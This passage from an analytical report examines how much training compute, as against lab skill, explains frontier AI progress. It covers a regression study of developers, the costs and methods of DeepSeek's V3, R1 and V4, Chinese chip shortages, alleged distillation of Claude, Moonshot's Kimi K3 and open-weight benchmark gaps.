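Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the LifeArchitect.ai figures are very uncertain, but argue that leaving out the most important closed models would be worse. They also repeated the analysis without these figures, and scaling was still the main source of progress at the frontier. This second analysis is their best answer to the criticism, and it means the guesses are unlikely to have produced the whole result.

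However, if the study counted an open model's total parameters, leaving out the guesses would not correct that model's compute. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them on each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with total parameters and 3.3 × 10²⁴ with active ones, which is 18 times less. The lower figure is consistent with DeepSeek V3's absence from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

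Overestimating a model's compute makes the model look less efficient by the same factor. If the study used total parameters for DeepSeek's models, DeepSeek's factor of 2.3, the lowest of the ten developers, is too low. Because of that possibility, the factor is poor evidence that DeepSeek used its chips badly.

### Rival labs at the same time

A separate regression on the larger half of the major developers' models, 61 in all, more directly addresses who leads. It controls for release period to avoid attributing two years of progress to compute.

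| Sample | Models | Compute coefficient | Variation explained by compute, period and developer | Left to individual models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 53% | 47% |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 64% | 36% |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.096 | 68% | 32% |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.467 | 61% | 39% |

Among the larger models, the compute coefficient is 0.467, less than half its value among the smaller ones. With that coefficient, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to 61%, compared with the 69% predicted by the full-sample coefficient. Across the four samples, developer effects explain 14% to 34% of the variation and shared progress explains 3% to 10%. This puts compute's own share among the larger models between 17% and 44%, at most about half the headline figure.

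The developer effects are large. At equal compute and in the same period, an OpenAI model would score about 67% where a Meta model scored 50%. In log-odds, xAI is 0.80 ahead of Meta, OpenAI 0.70, Anthropic 0.58, Google 0.42 and DeepSeek 0.41. In this group, a lead of 0.467 offsets a tenfold gap in training compute, so xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic could each have matched Meta with less than a tenth of its compute.

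The chip estimates for the end of 2025 differ about threefold between Google DeepMind and xAI. If their training compute differed by the same ratio, this coefficient would imply a difference of 0.22 log-odds. OpenAI's advantage over Google is larger, at 0.28, and xAI's is 0.38. Differences between developers were therefore large enough to outweigh the kind of compute gap that separates the leading American labs. This is evidence against the claim that compute determines their order, and it is consistent with the weak rank correlation among them.

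One comparison from early 2025 fits the same pattern. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought the huge GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

The compute factors for large models are less reliable than the log-odds. The conversion formula implies that OpenAI was about 31 times as efficient as Meta, and xAI about 52 times, which is hard to believe. Random errors in compute figures tend to push the coefficient towards zero, and because the formula divides by the coefficient, a low value inflates every factor. Shared progress rises from 7.5 times in the full sample to about 50 times here for the same reason. Nvidia ranks first in the full sample but last here, by more than 2 log-odds. With only 61 models from ten developers, one or two unusual models can change an estimate substantially.

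The developer effect may not be a substitute for chips, because part of it may come from compute used earlier, in research. The regression counts training compute but not research compute, which was the larger part of OpenAI's spending on development in 2024. A lab that used a large fleet of chips to find better methods would show a large developer effect, and a rival with few chips might not be able to match it.

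This makes the study's conclusion about access more defensible than its headline percentage. The study concludes that lasting leadership "appears unlikely without continued access to rapidly expanding compute resources". The positive return to compute in all four samples supports this, as does the possibility that research compute helps create the developer effects. But neither shows how much better than its rivals a lab will be if it gets the chips.

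### Other tests and reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues got similar results when they reran the regression with different curves in place of the log-odds, with quarterly periods, and with a smooth time trend. They also tested whether the return to compute had risen over time, as it might if new methods worked better at larger scale. The estimates rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

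They repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition mathematics problems, with 785 models. Shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute instead of 7.5-fold, and efficiency varied 186-fold among the major developers' models instead of 41-fold. The share of the top model's performance due to scaling fell from 75% in the early period to 73% in the late one, both below the headline range. Some labs may have worked especially hard on mathematics, which would help them on this test without making them better at everything.

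The main analysis excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues lacked data on the compute these models use when answering, and ignoring that compute would have made the models look too efficient. When the researchers added ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, the overall variance shares didn't change, but progress at the frontier became less dependent on scale.

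That exclusion matters more now than it did in March 2025, because almost all leading models since then have used reasoning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the training methods behind reasoning let a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the compute for its initial training on text. By that estimate, this one advance was a larger gain than all the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured. Epoch AI also notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the largest training runs grew much faster.

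Any lab that could learn the methods could make the same saving, so it didn't necessarily help labs with fewer chips catch up. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it learned to use the new methods at greater scale.

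## DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023, is the best-known counterexample to the claim that a lab needs a lot of compute to reach the frontier. In December 2024 it released V3, an open-weight model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and reported a training cost of about $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, which roughly matched o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The cost figure is believable but covers only a small part of what DeepSeek spent. DeepSeek's methods saved a lot of compute, though part of the saving was in line with falling costs across the industry. A chip shortage has held back its later models.

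### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per active parameter per token, training comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), also from DeepSeek staff, gives about 250 billion operations per token, which makes the total 3.7 × 10²⁴. Either figure is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, an older and weaker model.

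DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek priced the chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
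| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's reported figures are consistent with each other, although some observers suspected that the company had understated the cost. The initial training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts an H800's maximum at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ for the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used, so the chips ran at about 23% of their top speed. That is an ordinary rate, and Epoch AI considers the reported cost high, if anything, for a model of this design.

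The figure leaves out most of what it took to develop V3. DeepSeek notes that it excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and counts rent for the hours used instead of the price of the chips. V3 learned some of its reasoning from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the 5,000 hours of post-training almost certainly do not include the training of that model.

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including slower versions for China, and shared them with High-Flyer, which used some for trading. It estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. At that average purchase price, the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster would have cost about $65 million. DeepSeek had about 150 employees and reportedly offered some candidates more than $1.3 million.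 These figures are outside estimates.

The $5.6 million figure is still useful for comparing V3 with another lab's final training run. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars, so V3 was several times cheaper on that basis. But a new company couldn't build a model like V3 for $5.6 million unless it already knew which methods would work.

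### How the methods save compute and memory

V3's largest saving in compute comes from its mixture-of-experts design. A Transformer processes each token in a series of layers, and most of its parameters are in a part of each layer called the feed-forward network. A dense model runs the whole of this network on every token. In most of V3's layers, 256 small networks, called experts, replace it, along with one shared expert that handles every token. Each of these layers works in three steps:

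1. A router scores how well each of the 256 experts suits the token.
2. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, as does the shared expert.
3. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

About 653 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters belong to the 256-expert groups, so most of the model is unused for any given token. Zhao and colleagues compare V3's 250 billion operations per token with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. The design doesn't save memory in the same way, because the chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters.

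When the experts are spread over many chips and the router keeps choosing the same few, their chips become overloaded while others wait. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mainly relied on a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The adjustment affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their results get.

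The other problem is moving data between chips, which the H800's slow connections make worse. Epoch AI roughly estimates that just sending tokens to their experts could have taken 11 days, and that all the traffic between experts could have taken longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and scheduled the work so chips could compute while data was moving.

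Multi-head latent attention mainly saves memory when a model is generating text. To produce the next token, a model looks back at the earlier ones, and it stores two sets of numbers for each of them, called keys and values, to avoid recalculating them. This store is the KV cache, and it grows with the length of the conversation. V3 compresses a token's internal vector h into a much shorter vector c and keeps c instead:

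c = W₁h, keys = W₂c, values = W₃c

The model learns the matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃. V3 also stores a small extra key that records each token's position. Its cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 7 gigabytes instead of 52. This method requires extra arithmetic, so in long conversations V3's speed depends more on how fast its chips compute than on how fast they read memory, which Epoch AI describes as unusual for a language model.

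Training in 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit halves the memory those numbers take up and can, in theory, double the speed of the main calculations. It lowers V3's chip-hours but not its FLOP, because the number of operations stays the same. Since 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values, developers rescale the numbers to fit, but one unusually large value can then push all the others towards zero. DeepSeek rescaled in small groups, such as 128 values at a time, so that an outlier affected only its own group. It also added up partial results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training. Patel and colleagues note that leading American labs had already been training in 8 bits for some time.

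The last method, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, makes reinforcement learning cheaper. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training makes its successful answers more likely. The training program needs to know whether an answer was better than expected, and the standard method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict this. DeepSeek removed the second model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO generates a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

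advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model gives 16 answers to a question. Four are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once. This avoids the memory and compute the second model would need, but the model has to answer every question many times. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the question provides no training signal.

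### R1 and OpenAI's o1

R1 is V3 with additional training, most of it reinforcement learning. DeepSeek began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which practised on mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. It earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added readable examples, more reinforcement learning and training on general tasks.

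Patel and colleagues suggested in January 2025 that DeepSeek was withholding R1's compute figure because it would reveal a larger fleet of chips. DeepSeek later reported that R1 took 147,000 H800 GPU-hours on 512 chips, on top of V3's training, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million. DeepSeek's figure again excludes preparatory experiments, which the company ran with a smaller model on older A100 chips.

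DeepSeek reported 11 results for both R1 and o1, with o1 ahead on six and R1 on five. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and o1 79.2%. The gap was larger on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, where R1 scored 30% and o1 47%. Developers tend to publish results that favour their own models, so o1 was probably somewhat better overall.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates R1's total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's at 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much. R1's figure is fairly secure because most of that compute was used to train V3. Epoch AI calls the o1 figure speculative. The estimate is based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the additional training.

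OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek compared R1 with a newer version of o1, dated 17 December. R1 had caught up with the best reasoning model OpenAI was selling, but not with o3, a much stronger successor for which OpenAI had already published results.

### Skill or a falling cost curve

One reading of this history is that DeepSeek's skill replaced compute. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes V3 as extremely good for its training compute compared with similar models. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as V3 and performed much worse, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to V3's better design. Mertens and colleagues estimated a low efficiency factor for DeepSeek in their regression, but this is weak evidence against the reading because the low estimate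 may come from counting V3's inactive parameters.

The other reading is that training was getting cheaper for everyone and DeepSeek was close to the trend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued this in comments quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*. He said that costs fall about fourfold a year, so a new model should cost a third or a quarter as much as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in compute, so it would be "on trend" if it cost an eighth as much as they did. Eight times V3's cost is about $45 million, which is consistent with the tens of millions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost.

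Amodei runs a competitor and was calling for tighter chip restrictions, and his numbers favour his conclusion. He allowed for about a year of falling costs, but GPT-4o came out only seven months before V3. Over seven months, a fourfold annual decline reduces costs by a factor of 2.2, and the further factor of two for V3's quality is his own judgement.

The result of the same calculation for R1 and o1 depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If o1 was built on GPT-4o, seven months of progress separate the two base models. The table below uses the range of annual rates from Epoch AI and from Ho and colleagues, on the assumption that R1 and o1 are equally capable.

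| Annual fall in compute needed | Fall over seven months | Part of the tenfold gap left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 6.7 times |
| 6 times | 2.8 times | 3.5 times |
| 10 times | 3.8 times | 2.6 times |
| 50 times | 9.8 times | none |

With the two central rates, the general trend explains a factor of about three or four, leaving a factor of about three unexplained. DeepSeek's skill could account for the rest, but so could an error in the speculative o1 figure or any use of OpenAI's outputs in training. Even if DeepSeek's methods were more efficient than GPT-4o's, they weren't necessarily more efficient than those OpenAI was using by January 2025. Epoch AI's best guess at the time was that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in efficiency.

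DeepSeek also benefited from knowing that o1 worked. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1's announcement, some with much less training compute. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking a month before R1, and Patel and colleagues found that it beat R1 on the few benchmarks Google reported. They argued that reasoning was quick to copy because a lab could add it to an existing model and get large gains from relatively little compute. They expected later advances to take longer to match, as labs spent more on this kind of training. Epoch AI gives an earlier example: a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release.

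However, a lab can't easily take the lead by copying. Even if it understood a rival's method immediately, it would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival kept improving. American labs could also copy DeepSeek, which published its methods in detail. Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute at the frontier.

R1 is therefore good evidence that a lab can come within a few months of the frontier with about a tenth of the training compute, at least soon after a breakthrough that takes little compute to copy. It is weaker evidence that a lab can stay that close.

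### V4, V4.1 and the shortage of chips

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, saw chips as the company's main constraint even before V3. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, he said that bans on shipments of advanced chips were the problem and that money had never been.

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, in April 2026, 16 months after V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two versions. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, uses 13 billion for each token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Pro and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for Flash.

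V4-Pro used about three times as much training compute as V3. If it had kept up with the frontier trend of fivefold growth a year, it would have used more than eight times as much. DeepSeek's largest model of 2026 used only about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three years earlier. V4-Flash, however, is a strong case for efficiency. It used less training compute than V3, yet in DeepSeek's own tests its reasoning was comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 when it had a large thinking budget. That result depends partly on the extra compute it used when answering.

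DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best models by about 3 to 6 months. It based this on reasoning tests, where V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model did less well as an agent, approaching but not matching Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In *DeepSeek V4*, ChinaTalk considers the real gap larger than DeepSeek estimated.

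Accounts of the chips behind V4 conflict:

- ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips, and describes the company as stuck with an older generation of them.
- An unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's most advanced chips despite export controls, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. Reuters could not learn how the official knew.
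- Huawei said that its own Ascend chips did part of V4-Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*.

DeepSeek didn't specify whether it had used Nvidia chips, and Quartz (2026) notes that the split between Nvidia and Huawei is unknown. Nvidia chips most likely supplied most of the compute. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that in June a Huawei-led team put V4-Pro through further training on 1,000 Ascend chips. But the team wasn't DeepSeek's, and this was post-training, which for V3 and R1 took far less compute than the initial run. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chipmakers can support serving models but are struggling with training.

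The move to Huawei also seems to have delayed V4. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr, which ChinaTalk translates, blamed the delay on moving the training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips and on disagreements within the company. It also reported a serious training failure in mid-2025. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster gave the same hardware explanation. But the delay can't be attributed to chips alone, because DeepSeek also lost core researchers to companies such as Tencent and ByteDance and was short of money for larger models.

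When DeepSeek released V4, it said that a shortage of high-end compute limited how many requests V4-Pro could handle, and that it expected to cut the price once Huawei shipped more of its new Ascend 950 systems. Insiders told 36Kr that limited compute and cash had also led DeepSeek to postpone work on generating images and other media.

By September 2026 DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model that accepts text and images. On 2 December it published the software it uses to run this model for customers on Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The release shows that Huawei chips can run the model, but not which chips trained it.

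V4.1 Flash scored little more than half as high as the leader on the Intelligence Index in October, but this may understate what DeepSeek can do, because Flash is one of the lab's small models and a larger one was on the way. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in September that DeepSeek was training a model with 2 trillion parameters and planned to reach 8 trillion. It also reported that DeepSeek would rely on Chinese chips, especially Huawei's, for future training.

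That plan makes DeepSeek's progress depend on how many chips Huawei can make and how well they work for training. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and expect it to use mainly Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028. At the end of 2026, DeepSeek had about a fiftieth as much compute as OpenAI or Anthropic, a much wider gap than the tenfold difference in training compute between R1 and o1.

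## Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance

The top five Chinese developers have about a tenth as much compute as the top five American ones. By the scaling law, a lab with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods would be about eight and a half months behind. A lag of only four months would therefore need further explanation. In July 2026 the startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the lag, which observers had put at six to nine months, had fallen to between three and five.

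### Three ways to make up for fewer chips

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers three ways a lab with little compute might keep up: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than its rival. Suppose one lab has ten times another's compute. If a new method doubles the efficiency of both, the ratio of their effective compute is still ten. If only the lab with less compute can use the method, the ratio falls to five, and the expected lag falls from eight and a half months to six.

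Inventing better methods first is the only one of the three that could put a poorer lab ahead. A shortage of chips may encourage it, because researchers have to find ways to use less compute and a failed experiment wastes less of it on a small training run. Epoch AI still thinks the richer labs have the advantage. They have more compute to test whether ideas work at scale. They also pay more, with a junior researcher earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

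Copying takes less compute than developing the original, but the copy is often worse. RoseTTAFold, the academic answer to AlphaFold 2, may have used about half as much compute, but it scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Labs with plenty of compute can copy too, and may find it easier, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish more about their methods than OpenAI and Anthropic do. MiniMax and Zhipu, two other Chinese labs, still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't eliminated their research costs.

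Training on a rival's outputs comes closest to meeting the condition, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

### What distillation transfers

Distillation originally meant training a student model on the probabilities its teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives one word 60% and another 30%, the student learns that both were plausible. A lab that pays to use a competitor's model usually sees only the finished text, but people now call training on that text distillation as well.

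DeepSeek showed how much ability a smaller model can gain this way. It trained several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, the examples total about 4 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion used in V3's initial training. The table gives the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

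| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept 86% of R1's MATH score but only 36% of its AIME score. On GPQA, it scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The Qwen models had also learned a good deal from Alibaba's training on ordinary text before DeepSeek trained them on R1's outputs. Distillation therefore spared DeepSeek most of the training needed to teach them to reason, but it did not replace the earlier training needed to build a language model.

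How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that the distilled models needed several times less initial training compute than ordinary ones to reach a given GPQA score, and at least a hundred times less to reach a given MATH score. Evidence from wider sets of tests suggests savings near the lower end of this range. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time.

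From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but can't close it. If "several" means three to five, a gap of two to three times remains, which is a lag of two and a half to four and a half months under the scaling law. Interconnects estimated a similar lag after Kimi K3, but that is little evidence for Epoch's guess, because Interconnects thinks distillation from American models played at most a small part in K3.

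Distillation has other limits. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match it across the board, and small distilled models tend to be weak at recalling facts. A leading lab can also keep its best model to itself or sell it only to chosen customers. Models also learn to reason and use tools by trial and error in practice environments, which a lab has to build and run for itself. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot created 51.2 million small virtual machines for K3's reinforcement learning and testing. It then distilled nine specialist models of its own into K3.

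### The accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three labs had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

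DeepSeek allegedly prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished response, which produces worked examples for a reasoning model, and to grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The alleged amounts differ a great deal between the labs. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange:

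| Lab | Alleged exchanges | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |

The Qwen experiment used about 4 billion tokens, so Moonshot and MiniMax would have had more than enough to make a difference. DeepSeek would have had less than half as much, so it is hard to attribute its models to Claude's outputs.

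Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It hasn't published the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with these labs and supports export controls, and it used the accusations to argue that Chinese progress isn't evidence that the controls have failed. The exchange counts measure how much the labs allegedly took, but not how much their models improved as a result.

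In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build K3, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had become public only about two weeks before K3, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). He joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record.

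This is a good answer to the claim about Fable 5, because two weeks might be enough for some late fine-tuning but not for training a model of K3's size. It doesn't answer the February accusation, which was about earlier Claude models. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the July claims, saying that there was no actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET translated the statement in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

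### Kimi K3

Moonshot has roughly 300 employees. Days before it released K3, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" (quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). On 17 July Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on the then-current version of the Intelligence Index, placing it third behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), also said that the model trailed the two leaders overall. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought that in coding sessions K3 matched the best public models from the first quarter of the year, which would put it roughly four months behind.

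Much of K3's strength comes from its size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1 trillion for its predecessors and 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), says K3 uses 104 billion of them on each token, more than twice as many as V4-Pro. If Moonshot trained it on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, the initial training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. 8,000 H800s could finish that in three months at the speed DeepSeek got from its own. A lab far poorer than OpenAI can afford such a run if it concentrates its chips on one model.

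Moonshot also changed K3's design. In standard attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. In three-quarters of K3's attention layers, Moonshot replaced this with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it after each token, so computation grows in proportion to length. The summary loses some detail, so every fourth layer uses a full comparison, with keys and values compressed as in DeepSeek's models. Another change lets later layers draw directly on the results of much earlier ones, which otherwise fade as they pass through K3's 93 layers.

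Moonshot says that these changes, along with better data and training recipes, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency across the industry improved by a factor of about 6 a year, so this gain is not unusual. Moonshot's figure may leave out some of the gains from reinforcement learning, but it gives little reason to think that the lab was inventing faster than everyone else.

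Many of the ideas weren't exclusive to Moonshot. Kimi Delta Attention builds on academic work from 2024, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3's arrangement of experts as essentially the same as that in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. American labs can use all of this too, so by Epoch AI's condition it shouldn't narrow the gap for long.

Several observers gave Moonshot's researchers more credit. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind thought the results "impossible to explain through distillation alone". Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, wrote that an extremely talented small team had made up for a lot of the compute deficit. Moonshot's own explanation is closer to the scaling law. It argues in its technical report that open-weight labs have improved reinforcement learning and the use of compute after release, but have barely increased the scale of initial training.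 Moonshot expects the gap to the best closed models to widen unless these labs increase that scale.

### The open-weight gap on old and new tests

Artificial Analysis' scores seem to show the gap narrowing and then widening sharply. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models 6 points behind GPT-5.5 in April. The gap to the leader was 3 points on version 4.3 of the index and 12 on version 5 in October, when Claude Opus 5.5 led Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot hadn't yet released K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best models people could download were 26 points behind.

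The jump from 3 to 12 happened when the tests changed, so it doesn't mean that Chinese models suddenly became worse. One possible cause is that 60% of version 5 relies on private questions or answers. Labs can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their models' scores. If Chinese labs did this more than American ones, their models' scores would fall more on private tests.

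The published weights and scores make it possible to check where the 12 points come from:

| Test | Private | Weight | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2 | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| Five other tests | Mixed | 50% | – | – | about 1 or less |

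Artificial Analysis doesn't list the private tests in one place, but its descriptions and the 60% total imply that the two science and knowledge tests at the top aren't private. Those two account for more than half of the 12-point gap, and the private coding and physics tests account for at least 4.3 points. Some of that was probably in the old 3-point gap, since the index already included an earlier form of the physics test. So new private tests probably caused no more than about half of the 9-point widening.

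K3 also came second in July on AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office projects. This counts against the idea that it had simply memorised public tests. A public test can expose a lab that has prepared for particular benchmarks too, if the test is new to the index and nobody has yet optimised for it.

An earlier revision of the index had a similar effect. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April but 44 on the version in use in July. GPT-5.5's lead over K2.6 grew from 6 points to about 13, putting it roughly level with K3, although neither GPT-5.5 nor K2.6 had changed. This suggests that Chinese models do better on established tests than on new ones, and that the 3-point gap understated how far behind they were.

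Twelve points may overstate the gap in some skills. K3.1 Pro, for example, led the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic warned in September that GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (now Z.ai), rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking, Ruberry reports. Yet GLM-5.3 scored only 32 on version 5.

### ByteDance and Alibaba

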